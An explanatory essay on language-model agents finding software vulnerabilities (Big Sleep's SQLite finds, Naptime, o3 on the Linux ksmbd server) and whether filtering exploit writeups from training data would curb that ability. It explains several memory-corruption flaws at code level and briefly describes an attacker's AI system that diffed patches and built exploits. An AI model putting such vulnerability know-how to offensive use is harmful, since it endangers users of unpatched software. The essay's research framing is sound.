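# Finding Software Vulnerabilities by Reasoning from Code: What AI-Found Zero-Days Show About Withholding Exploit Writeups

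## What it means to work out a software flaw from the code

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a rule its users rely on, such as who may read or change data. For decades people found these flaws by reading code and running automated tests, and since 2024 AI systems have found them too. These systems are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and code. In autumn 2024, Project Zero, a vulnerability research team at Google, reported that an AI agent named Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of that kind in widely used software.

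Finds like this one bear on whether developers should remove exploit writeups from training data. Training data includes many of these writeups, which explain how someone found or exploited a particular vulnerability, or how an exploitation technique works. Whether removing them would make a model worse at finding and exploiting flaws depends on where that ability comes from. A flaw is in the code itself, so a reader who knows the programming language and a few general kinds of error can in principle work it out without having read about it. In practice the reader also has to know where to look, and the source of that knowledge is less obvious.

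### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, which careful review can reduce by a factor of ten to a hundred. Most of these bugs are not security vulnerabilities, and only some vulnerabilities are useful to an attacker.

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, such as reading private files or running the attacker's own code on someone else's machine. A proof of concept only shows that a vulnerability can be reached, usually by crashing the program. Turning a flaw into an exploit is separate work. Ablon and Bogart studied the records of a private research group and found that the median time from finding a vulnerability to having a working exploit was 22 days, with a range of 1 to 955 days. A person could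 be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and the same may be true of a model, so writeups might matter for one task and hardly at all for the other.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers when someone finds it. Ablon and Bogart use the term more broadly, for any vulnerability without a public patch, even if the developers know of it. Once the flaw has been disclosed and patched, it is called an N-day, and it still endangers every system that has not been updated.

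Flaws also fall into classes, general kinds of error that can each be defined in a few sentences. In memory corruption, a program reads or writes memory outside the area it should use. In injection, a program interprets untrusted data as code or as a command. In a missing permission check, a program performs an action without checking whether the user is allowed to request it.

### A buffer of sixteen bytes

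The fragment below is invented. It is in C, the language of most operating system kernels and of much older network software.

```c
void store_name(const char *data, size_t len)
{
    char name[16];

    if (len > 64)
        return;

    memcpy(name, data, len);
    /* ... use name ... */
}
```

The function receives data and its length, copies the data into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) and then uses it. Working out the flaw requires premises from three places.

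1. The rules of the language. `char name[16]` reserves exactly 16 bytes. `memcpy` copies as many bytes as its last argument specifies and takes no account of the size of the destination. C adds no check of its own, and its standard leaves the result of writing past the end of a buffer undefined.
2. The code. The function gives up only if `len` is greater than 64, so every length from 0 to 64 reaches the copy.
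3. The definition of the class. A write outside the memory that the program meant to use is memory corruption.

A length of 64 passes the check, which rejects only lengths greater than 64. `memcpy` then writes 64 bytes to a buffer that holds 16, and the other 48 go into the memory next to it. Any length from 17 to 64 overruns the buffer by `len` − 16 bytes, so 48 is the maximum. By the definition in the third premise, this is memory corruption.

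The mistake is a vulnerability only if someone outside the program can choose the length and the data, which the fragment doesn't show. If every caller passes a short name from a fixed list, the mistake is only a bug, but if one caller passes on whatever arrives from the network, a stranger can overwrite part of the program's memory. Finding out which is true means reading the callers, and in a real program that is often most of the work. The buffer may be in one file and the check in another, and the number 64 may be a constant that a third programmer raised years later.

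The derivation is also still far from an exploit. The contents of the neighbouring 48 bytes depend on the compiler, the operating system and the defences that both add. None of that can be worked out from the C manual and these few lines of code.

No step relied on an account of an earlier overflow, and someone who had studied a hundred writeups would arrive at the same 48 bytes. The writeups might have helped that reader decide where to begin. Limits and buffer sizes often stop matching as programs age, and in a million lines of code it makes sense to start with the places that copy data whose length comes from outside the program. There is therefore a serious case that writeups matter for the search, but the proof is usually short once somebody is looking at the right few lines.

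### Four kinds of text a model may have read

Derivation means working out a flaw from the code, while recall means reproducing a flaw described in the training data. In practice, the two mix. For example, a reviewer might distrust length checks because of something they read long ago, and then find a new faulty one. The reviewer recalled the habit of distrusting length checks but derived the flaw. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what kind of text could have supplied each part.

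| Text in the training data | What it would contain for the buffer above | Does zero-day status rule it out? | Would removing exploit writeups remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of this very flaw | A report that `store_name` overruns its buffer by 48 bytes | Yes, if nobody had written about it | Partly; patch notes might stay |
| Writeups of other flaws and of techniques | How someone found and exploited an overflow in another program | No | Yes |
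| Short definitions of flaw classes | Two sentences on memory corruption | No | Only if the filter also catches textbooks |
| Ordinary code and documentation | The manual entry for `memcpy`; millions of lines of C | No | No |

A model cannot have memorized a flaw that the developers did not know about and nobody else had written about. The same is true of a flaw that became public only after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. In both cases, the model may still have been trained on many accounts of similar flaws. Finding a zero-day therefore shows that the model did not recall the answer from its training data, but not how much the rest of that data helped.

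Some of that training text has nothing to do with security. In the SQLite case, Google Project Zero noticed that the model often used a particular built-in database feature when writing tests, without first looking up which features existed. The researchers remarked that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did. Manuals and ordinary example code could supply that kind of knowledge, and a filter aimed at exploit writeups would not remove them.

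Whether a flaw was unknown also needs checking case by case. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and much of the web, patched two critical, many-year-old vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI models. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation's post-mortem, the maintainers had known of the underlying issue for two years and had not at first considered it a concern. If any of that discussion was public before a model's training cutoff, the model could have been trained on it. On the strict definition, a flaw whose cause the developers already know is a doubtful zero-day, even if the attack is new.

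A transcript of a model's reasoning does not show whether the model worked out a flaw from general principles or recognized it from examples. If a model comments that a length check looks too permissive, it may have learned to suspect this from a definition of memory corruption, from a hundred writeups, or from thousands of small fixes in public code repositories where programmers tightened similar checks. The written reasoning would look the same in each case.

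A comparison of two models would settle how much exploit writeups contribute to finding flaws. Both would be trained in the same way on the same data, except that one would never see the writeups, and both would then search the same unfamiliar programs. If the model without writeups did worse, the gap would measure their contribution, while finding the same flaws at the same rate would mean they contributed little. Exploitation would need its own test, for the reason already given. The practical way to run this experiment is pretraining filtering, which removes chosen texts before a model's first training. One weakness is that the four kinds of text overlap. For example, a code change with the note "fix overflow in parser" is both an ordinary development record and a very short account of a flaw. A filter strict enough to catch it would also remove much ordinary code, and researchers could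 no longer tell which loss had lowered the model's score.

Evidence from before language models could read code also bears on the question. Some comes from testing tools that used no written material, and some from people who independently found the same flaw.

### Finding flaws by machine, without any reading

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published the first well-known experiment in 1990. They fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of them.

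Modern fuzzers are less blind because they measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input runs. An engineer first writes a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes an input to the function under test, and supplies a few sample inputs. The fuzzer changes one of these at random, by flipping bits or cutting and splicing, and runs the target on the result. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise, it discards the input. After millions of rounds, the kept inputs reach code deep in the program, although the fuzzer has no information about what the program is for.

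A crash is an unreliable signal, however. In the buffer example, an overrun of one or two bytes might land in unused space and do no visible harm. Engineers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report an invalid memory access when it happens. The fuzzer then only has to try any length between 17 and 64, because the seventeenth byte triggers the report.

The largest public record of what fuzzing can do comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that after five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day, and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. The latest totals on the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, from May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

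The fuzzer didn't need an exploit writeup to find any of those 13,000 flaws, but it did need a definition of memory corruption. A sanitizer is that definition written as code, and the people who wrote it knew why invalid memory accesses matter. OSS-Fuzz therefore supports the claim that a definition of the flaw class, the program and a means of search are enough to find a great many flaws. That is evidence about the flaws, and only indirectly about language models. A fuzzer compensates for having little knowledge by trying a very large number of inputs, while a model that reads code tries far fewer ideas and has to choose them better. Writeups could still help the model choose well.

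Fuzzing misses some bugs, which is why there were any left for AI systems to find. A fuzzer can only test code that its targets reach. The Hacker News (2024) reported on a memory error in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google said the error had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written fuzz targets could not have found it. It was found with a target written by a language model, a method Google had added to OSS-Fuzz in 2023. Google also pointed out that running every line of a function does not prove it is free of bugs, because the same line can be safe with one set of values and unsafe with another. Google Project Zero ran into this problem with the SQLite flaw. The team failed to find the flaw again in 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing and concluded that coverage was a poor guide to this particular error.

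Fuzzers also miss some classes of flaw. If a program lets the wrong person read a file, nothing crashes, no memory access is invalid, and the fuzzer records a normal run. A machine can look for such errors only after someone has written down who is supposed to read what in that program.

### When separate people find the same flaw

In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL within days of each other. It had been in the code for years. Neither had a description of the flaw to learn from, so each must have found it by examining the program in some way.

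Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often people independently find the same vulnerability. Both were written with governments in mind, because an intelligence agency that keeps a vulnerability secret for its own use is relying on nobody else finding it, and this rate indicates how risky that is.

Ablon and Bogart obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits, and the vulnerabilities behind them, from a private group that develops exploits for customers. They defined a collision as an outside party discovering and publicly disclosing a vulnerability that the group was holding. They divided the fourteen years into equal intervals and calculated the share of the group's vulnerabilities that had become public by the end of each interval, removing those before moving to the next. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full fourteen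 years, with none removed, about 40% had become public.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted duplicate reports among 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, from four open-source projects. Two or more separate parties had reported 12.7% of the vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 records), 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system (77 of 352) and 3.5% for OpenSSL (2 of 57). For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. One vulnerability had eleven duplicates.

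The yearly figures, under 6% in one study and 10.8% to 21.9% in the other, measure different things. Ablon and Bogart compared one private stock with what the rest of the world made public. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties who reported to the same developer, which gives many more chances of a match. The studies also covered different software. The private group chose its vulnerabilities for use in operations, and roughly 60% of them were in closed-source products. Chrome, Firefox and Android, which Herr and colleagues studied, have public code and pay rewards that attract many researchers. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private exploit developers look for different kinds of flaws than public researchers do and use different techniques, so the two groups seldom find the same flaws.

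Both methods probably undercount rediscoveries. Neither dataset includes people who find a vulnerability and keep quiet. Herr and colleagues can count a duplicate only if it is reported between the first report and the public notice, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already fixed. Their count also misses duplicates that were never recorded, including the best-known rediscovery, Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's own list credits to Mehta alone. However, some of the pairs they did count may not have been independent, which would make the counts too high. Researchers watch one another's work, and when a respected one publishes several flaws in the same product, others start looking there.

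For the question of training data, rediscovery shows that finding a flaw does not require a record of it. It is much weaker evidence on whether writeups in general are needed, because nearly all the people in these data had presumably read them for years. The Chrome data are a partial exception because Herr and colleagues counted ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system, as a separate party. Some of the duplicates therefore pair an outside report with one from a program that had read no writeups.

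Two firms working separately also found PHP flaws in 2026, this time with AI models. According to the timelines in OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Calif found several routes of attack on 1 August, and a second firm, Wiz, found the first of the flaws on 19 August. UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a report in TIME, dates the start of Wiz's work to early August. A researcher had asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another web publishing system. Eight hours later, the agent reported that it did not, but that it had noticed a problem in PHP. Both firms used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their discoveries were less independent than those of Heartbleed because whatever GPT-5.6 Sol had learned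 in training was available to both firms.

The same episode shows that noticing a weakness is different from being able to exploit it. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED's reporting, states that some of the underlying issues came to light in 2024, but those who knew of them thought they were too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher explained that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker, "at least, not a human one," could have used it.

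### The classes were discoveries too

The derivation of the 48 bytes relied on a definition of memory corruption that somebody had to work out first. The idea that a missing check on memory could let an intruder take control of a machine dates back to at least 1972, when James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described a routine that failed to check addresses and so let a user overwrite part of the operating system. The idea took much longer to become common knowledge. Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) analysed a worm that had spread partly by overflowing a buffer in a Unix network service. In 1996 Elias Levy, under the name Aleph One, published *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, the tutorial from which a generation learned the method. Injection into database queries reached print in 1998, in an article by Jeff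 Forristal in the hacker magazine *Phrack*.

Format strings are the strongest evidence that a language manual is not enough to work out a flaw from code. C's printing functions take a template as an argument, and a program that uses untrusted text as the template gives whoever supplied the text access to its memory. The C documentation of the 1970s contained everything needed to see this, but people did not think to look for it. Programmers read and wrote such calls for some twenty years before security researchers recognised them as a class of vulnerability, which Tim Newsham set out in *Format String Attacks* (2000).

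So a model trained on only code and manuals, with no security text, might well fail where a model that also had a page of definitions would succeed. But this argument applies only to the definitions, which are short and very widely copied. They appear in programming textbooks, compiler warnings and sanitizer documentation. Removing exploit writeups would leave the definitions in place, and removing the definitions too would take out a good part of what teaches a model to write safe code.

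Exploitation techniques are harder to summarize. When operating systems began to stop programs from running data as code, attackers began reusing fragments of code already in memory. Hovav Shacham's *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007), published nineteen years after the worm, showed how general that approach could be. The idea fits in a sentence, but making it work against a particular system takes many more details, which practitioners have recorded in writeups. If withholding writeups has any effect, it is more likely to be on exploitation than on finding a flaw by noticing that 64 is larger than 16.

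## SQLite, 2024: a search that began from an earlier code change

In October 2024, Big Sleep found a stack buffer underflow in SQLite. This memory error meant the program could write just below the start of a buffer on the stack, the region where a function keeps its temporary variables. Google Project Zero reported the flaw early that month, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. The researchers gave it a recent change to the code and asked whether related problems remained, rather than asking for an open-ended search of all of SQLite.

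### Naptime: the same models with better tools

Big Sleep grew out of an earlier Project Zero system called Naptime. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. The tests they used are small programs, each with a memory flaw. The programs are computer-generated, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. In Meta's version, the model received a program's source code and had to reply, without reasoning first, with a single input that would trigger the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests.

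Glazunov and Brand placed the same model in a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Theirs had four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of any function and every place that refers to it;
- a Python interpreter, for exact calculations and for building complicated inputs;
- a debugger, which runs the program with a sanitizer and can pause it to inspect its variables;
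- a reporter, through which the model claims success or gives up, and which triggers an automatic check of any claim.

With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single attempt of up to 16 steps and 1.00 in ten attempts. Without them, it reached only 0.20 in twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt. On a harder set of memory corruption tests, the model scored 0.76 in twenty attempts with the scaffold, but some of those programs contained an unintended check that was very easy to crash. After the researchers removed it, the score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for the original prompt with a sanitizer.

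The wording of the task also affected the results. The score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on the buffer overflow tests when the prompt stated that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability.

None of these gains came from further training. A low score can mean that a model had no way to test its ideas or lacked clear instructions. A comparison between a model trained on exploit writeups and one trained without them would therefore have to give both a good scaffold, or it might miss a real difference. Glazunov and Brand also warned that their results covered only part of the job, because every test program has a flaw and receives its input by the same route, whereas much of the work on real software is finding where to look.

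### Variant analysis

Project Zero decided where to look by using variant analysis, which means searching for flaws related to a known flaw or a recent code change. Human researchers and attackers have long worked this way, and the team had repeatedly seen attackers exploit close relatives of flaws that developers had already patched. A programmer who misunderstands a rule in one function may well have misunderstood it in another, and a patch often fixes only the reported instance.

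The team also thinks a known starting point suits a language model because it replaces a very open-ended task with a specific theory that a similar bug probably exists near the earlier one.

The researchers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in a US government contest, had found a less serious flaw there earlier in 2024. They collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to a program's code, and discarded by hand those that were trivial or touched only documentation. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the commit message, which describes the change, and the diff, which lists the lines removed and added. The agent also had the project's full current code, a code browser and a debugger. Its task was to look for related issues that the change might have left unfixed.

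The seed commit for the successful run was large, and its purpose was not obvious. It changed how SQLite looks up conditions that several branches of a query share. According to the agent's summary, the old code could have produced slow queries or wrong results. That describes an ordinary correctness fix, and neither the summary nor the diff is an exploit writeup.

### From −1 to −2

SQLite has virtual tables, whose rows come from code instead of stored data. One of them generates a series of numbers and has columns for the start, stop and step size. When a query sets a condition on a virtual table, SQLite passes that table's planning function a description of the condition, including the number of the column it applies to. The fragment below, simplified and with variables renamed, shows what the series table's function did with that number.

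```c
int slots[7];

pos = column - 1;
assert(pos >= 0 && pos <= 2);
slots[pos] = i;
```

Start, stop and step are columns 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting 1 gives positions 0, 1 and 2, all inside the seven-entry array. But the column number can also be −1, a special value meaning that the condition applies to the row's built-in identifier. Subtracting 1 then gives −2.

C allows a program to use a negative position and counts backwards from the start of the array, so the last line writes two entries before the start, or 8 bytes with the usual 4-byte integers. In the build that Project Zero examined, half of a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, was stored there. After the write, the function would use this pointer in the next round of its loop and read from a wrong address, so the researchers considered the flaw probably exploitable. With another compiler or other settings, something else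 might be stored there.

The source contains everything needed to derive the error, as it did for the sixteen-byte buffer. A comment next to the field's definition gives the meaning of −1, and the planning function contains the subtraction and the array. The error is hard to spot because the comment and the subtraction are in different parts of a large program, and each looks harmless on its own.

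The function broke a rule that SQLite's programmers had written in the `assert` line, which requires the position to be 0, 1 or 2. Debug builds, which developers use for testing, include such assertions and stop the program as soon as one fails. Release builds leave them out, so the write would go ahead, and the program might crash later, somewhere else, or not at all. Project Zero gave the agent a debug build, so the program stopped just before the bad write, with a message that named the broken rule. This made the agent's task considerably easier, because it did not have to recognize memory corruption in a program that seemed to be running normally.

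### A vague hypothesis and a different bug

The agent first read the diff and guessed that a vulnerability was most likely to be in the general query-planning functions the commit had changed. After exploring that code, it modified the test that came with the commit and ran it. The test failed because it relied on an optional extension that the researchers' build did not include.

The agent worked out from the error message what was missing, searched the source for virtual tables that SQLite includes by default, and listed several. It chose the number-series table as a starting point. At this stage, it suspected only "incorrect constraint handling", where a constraint is a condition in a query. In a later test, the general planning code called the series table's own planning function, where the assertion failed. The agent had found a bug in a function that the seed commit had not been about.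 Project Zero described the link between the bug and the commit as loose, and said this is common in manual variant analysis, where understanding one bug leads a researcher to others.

The agent's reasoning became exact only after the crash. It traced the failure to the column field, identified −1 as the value that would break the rule, wrote a short test for that case, and produced a summary that the researchers thought was almost ready to send to the developers. It listed two of the table's columns in the wrong order, but this made no difference because the faulty value matched neither column.

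The agent's suspicion led it to run a test in the right area, and it worked out that −1 becomes −2 in the function only after an assertion failed. Human researchers often work this way, a comparison Project Zero also made. The run is good evidence that the model could explain an unfamiliar flaw from the code, but weaker evidence that it could have predicted the flaw by reading alone. Project Zero published highlights from one successful run and did not say how many runs found nothing, so the success rate is unknown.

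In other runs, the model often used the built-in series table without looking it up, relying on knowledge of SQLite and not on an exploit writeup. In the published run, it searched for the available virtual tables first.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

Fuzzers had targeted SQLite for years without finding the flaw, even though the test that exposes it is very short. Project Zero investigated and found that much of the reason was how the fuzzers were configured. The OSS-Fuzz setup for SQLite did not include the series table. A second setup contained a version of the planning function from before the error was introduced. A third could test the same program that the agent had tested, but hardly anyone seemed to be using it.

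The researchers used this third setup for their own 150 CPU-hour attempt with the fuzzer AFL. AFL failed to find the flaw even though its sample inputs contained the relevant keywords. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms did not solve the problem either. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if one of its samples was already very close to the right query.

The simplified fragment suggests why coverage helped so little. The same lines run whether the column number is 1 or −1, so trying −1 adds no coverage there. The team acknowledged that AFL is also poorly suited to SQL. Most random changes to a query break its grammar, so SQLite rejects the changed query before planning begins.

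Project Zero thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent, and it did not claim that the agent was better than fuzzing in general.

Two years later, *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, on V8, the engine in Chrome. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap in the bugs reported. Comparing reported bugs tends to underestimate overlap, presumably because developers fix a flaw that one tool finds before the other reaches it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60%. Even by that estimate, each method can find many flaws that the other cannot, and Groß recommends using both. The 2024 caution about how the agent compares with fuzzers no longer applies to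 V8, where Big Sleep found more vulnerabilities than a very specialized fuzzer.

### CVE-2025-6965: a flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced a second SQLite find, listed publicly as CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw known only to attackers, "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", the company's group that tracks hackers. He believed it was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

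The root cause resembles that of the 2024 flaw, since in both cases the program used a negative position in an array. *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a message to a public security mailing list, reproduces Google's technical advisory. SQLite numbered the columns involved in certain summarizing queries and at one point cut that number from 32 bits to 16. The largest signed 16-bit number is 32,767, and the next value up wraps round to −32,768, so with enough columns the position became negative. Debug builds stopped at an assertion, while release builds read outside the array and then wrote to the same place.

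How Big Sleep found this flaw is less clear. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately identify the vulnerability. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not say what the indicators were. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability. Her remark suggests that Big Sleep had two versions to compare, though she does not say which ones or why.

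So the intelligence group supplied at least the knowledge that an unknown flaw existed and some clue to it, and the agent helped locate the flaw. How hard that was depends on the undisclosed indicators. If they included part of the attackers' input, the task was close to explaining a known failure. If they showed only that SQLite was the target, the agent had to search a whole database engine, though with evidence that a flaw existed, which researchers usually lack.

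The official catalogue entry supports a more modest account than the announcement. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder and credits Big Sleep with assistance. Google scored the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* also rates it below critical, because an attacker must already be able to send complex queries to SQLite. The case shows that an agent can be useful when people know that a flaw exists but not what it is. It is much weaker evidence of independent derivation than the 2024 find, for which Project Zero published the seed, the tools and part of the transcript.

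### Big Sleep's later record

In August 2025, Google announced the first batch of 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists the video processor FFmpeg and the image processor ImageMagick among the affected programs. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* adds printer software, a small JavaScript engine and the Redis database, and reports impact ratings from low to high. A human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them, and the company withheld technical details under its 90-day disclosure policy, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. The batch showed that Big Sleep could find vulnerabilities in programs other than SQLite, but the announcement included no transcripts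 or starting points, so readers can learn little from it about how the agent found any particular flaw.

Big Sleep also found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, according to the browser's security team at Google. In early 2026, the team built a separate Gemini-based system to search the rest of the browser. Its finds included a sandbox escape (a way out of the restricted process in which Chrome handles web pages) that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs across two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. That total comes from a whole programme of automated searching and repair, so it does not measure Big Sleep's own results. The programme also checks every new change to Chrome within 24 hours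 and stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026.

### How much the seed gave away

Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, read the first SQLite find as pattern matching, since a model given a description of an earlier vulnerability is good at spotting new ones like it. This describes variant analysis in general better than it describes the published run. That run began from a code change that the agent itself described as functional, and the flaw was in another function and had a different cause, so the agent had no pattern to copy that would have led it to the flaw. The earlier change pointed it to the code that plans queries on virtual tables and gave it a reason to suspect how conditions were handled there.

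Patch diffing, which compares a program before and after a security fix to work out what the fix repaired, gives the searcher far more information than variant analysis. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Patch diffing recovers an N-day, whose location the developers have in effect published, while variant analysis can find a zero-day, because the developers don't yet know about the neighbouring flaw.

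On this evidence, an agent in a seeded search works out the flaw itself but only partly works out where to look. The 2024 error was a zero-day, so the agent had to establish for itself that −1 reached the planning function and became −2. But Project Zero chose the commits, discarded the unpromising ones and supplied a build that would stop at the error. The task would have been harder if the agent had to choose its own starting point, and experience from old writeups could plausibly help most with that choice.

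In variant analysis, however, the agent gets much of that help from its prompt when it runs. Every open-source project's commit messages and diffs are public, so an agent can be given them even if its model never saw them in training. Google goes further with Chrome by letting its models consult a knowledge base built from the browser's change history and previously disclosed vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities*, 2026). Attackers can do much the same. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes an attack system that Google discovered on an exposed server. The system compared code from before and after security patches to identify flaws, then developed exploits for them. Its operator ran the language models locally and could have given them any public patch or writeup that their developers had left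 out of the training data.

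## The Linux file server, 2025: source code and the name of a flaw class

Big Sleep could run SQLite, and it worked out the exact error only after the program had stopped at an assertion. In spring 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan sent source code to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with no tools or scaffold, so the model could read the code but not run it. One of its replies described a zero-day in ksmbd, a Linux file server, as Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025).

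ksmbd is the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It uses SMB, the protocol behind shared folders on Windows. Because ksmbd runs inside the kernel and accepts requests from other machines, memory corruption in it can, at worst, let a stranger run code with full control of the computer.

### A flaw Heelan already knew

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand and had found several flaws. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he tested it on one of them, CVE-2025-37778.

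For each session, ksmbd stores a record of the logged-in user. If a client logs in again on a valid session using Kerberos, a common network login system, ksmbd releases the old record and calls a function that should supply a new one. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, that function can return without supplying one, and the code that called it then uses the released memory, a flaw known as a use-after-free. The kernel may have put other data in that memory by then, which ksmbd would treat as the old record.

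Heelan thought he could explain this Kerberos flaw to a colleague in ten minutes. It is still not obvious, because a reader has to see that the code releases the record, fails to replace it on one path, and later uses it in another function.

He gave o3:

- about 3,300 lines of ksmbd's source code, or 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text);
- a short account of what ksmbd is, how it is organized and its threat model, meaning who might attack it and how they could reach it;
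- an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws;
- strong guidance against reporting flaws that were not real.

In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told the model to write out the path from the program's entry point to the flaw and work out how an attacker could get the outcome needed at every condition on that path. He also told it to ask for any important definition that was missing. He had not tested whether any of this helped, and he compared writing the prompt to saying a prayer.

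Heelan wanted to select the code in a way that an automated tool could copy. He started from the function that handles the "session setup" command and added the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He also included the shared code that reads a request, passes it to the right handler and closes the connection. But he chose a depth of three because the known flaw required it, so someone searching for an unknown flaw would have to guess the depth.

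o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, found it in 3 of 100, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan reports that o3 saw no bug in another 66 runs and that the "remaining 28 reports" were false. These figures add up to 102. One possible explanation is that he counted runs in the first two cases and reports in the last, so that 26 runs produced 28 false reports, but he does not explain the difference.

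The samples are too small to rank the models with confidence. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%, and the gap between 8 and 3 successes could easily be chance. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would still fail all 100 runs about one time in eight, so Sonnet 3.5's zero successes do not show that it could never find the flaw.

### Two connections and one user record

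Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all of ksmbd's commands at once, along with the connection code, for a total of about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a flaw he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. The fragment below shows the relevant code, simplified and with functions renamed.

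```c
wait_for_requests(conn);      /* this connection only */

if (sess->user) {
    free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

The code waits for unfinished requests on the connection where the logoff arrived, then releases the user record and sets the pointer to null, meaning it points to nothing. This would be safe if every session had only one connection, but since version 3.0 SMB has allowed a second connection to join an existing session, and the code doesn't wait for requests on that one. In the table, connection A logs off while connection B is still working.

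| Step | Connection A | Connection B | User record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Starts a request that will need the user record | In memory |
| 2 | Receives a logoff and waits for its own requests | Still working | In memory |
| 3 | Releases the record | Still working | Released, but the session still holds its address |
| 4 | Has not yet reached the next line | Reads the record | Use-after-free |
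| 5 | Sets the pointer to null | Still working | Released, and the session no longer holds its address |

The kernel's standard protection against this is a reference count, which records how many parts of a program are using an object. The program releases the object only when the count reaches zero. According to o3's report, ksmbd counts references to the session but not to the user record inside it. Connection B therefore keeps the session in memory, but connection A can still release the user record.

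Setting the pointer to null does not fix the flaw, because the release and the assignment are separate steps and connection B can use the old address between them. If B reads the pointer after step 5, it gets null, and using null as an address can crash the kernel. A fix has to prevent any connection from releasing the record while another might still use it.

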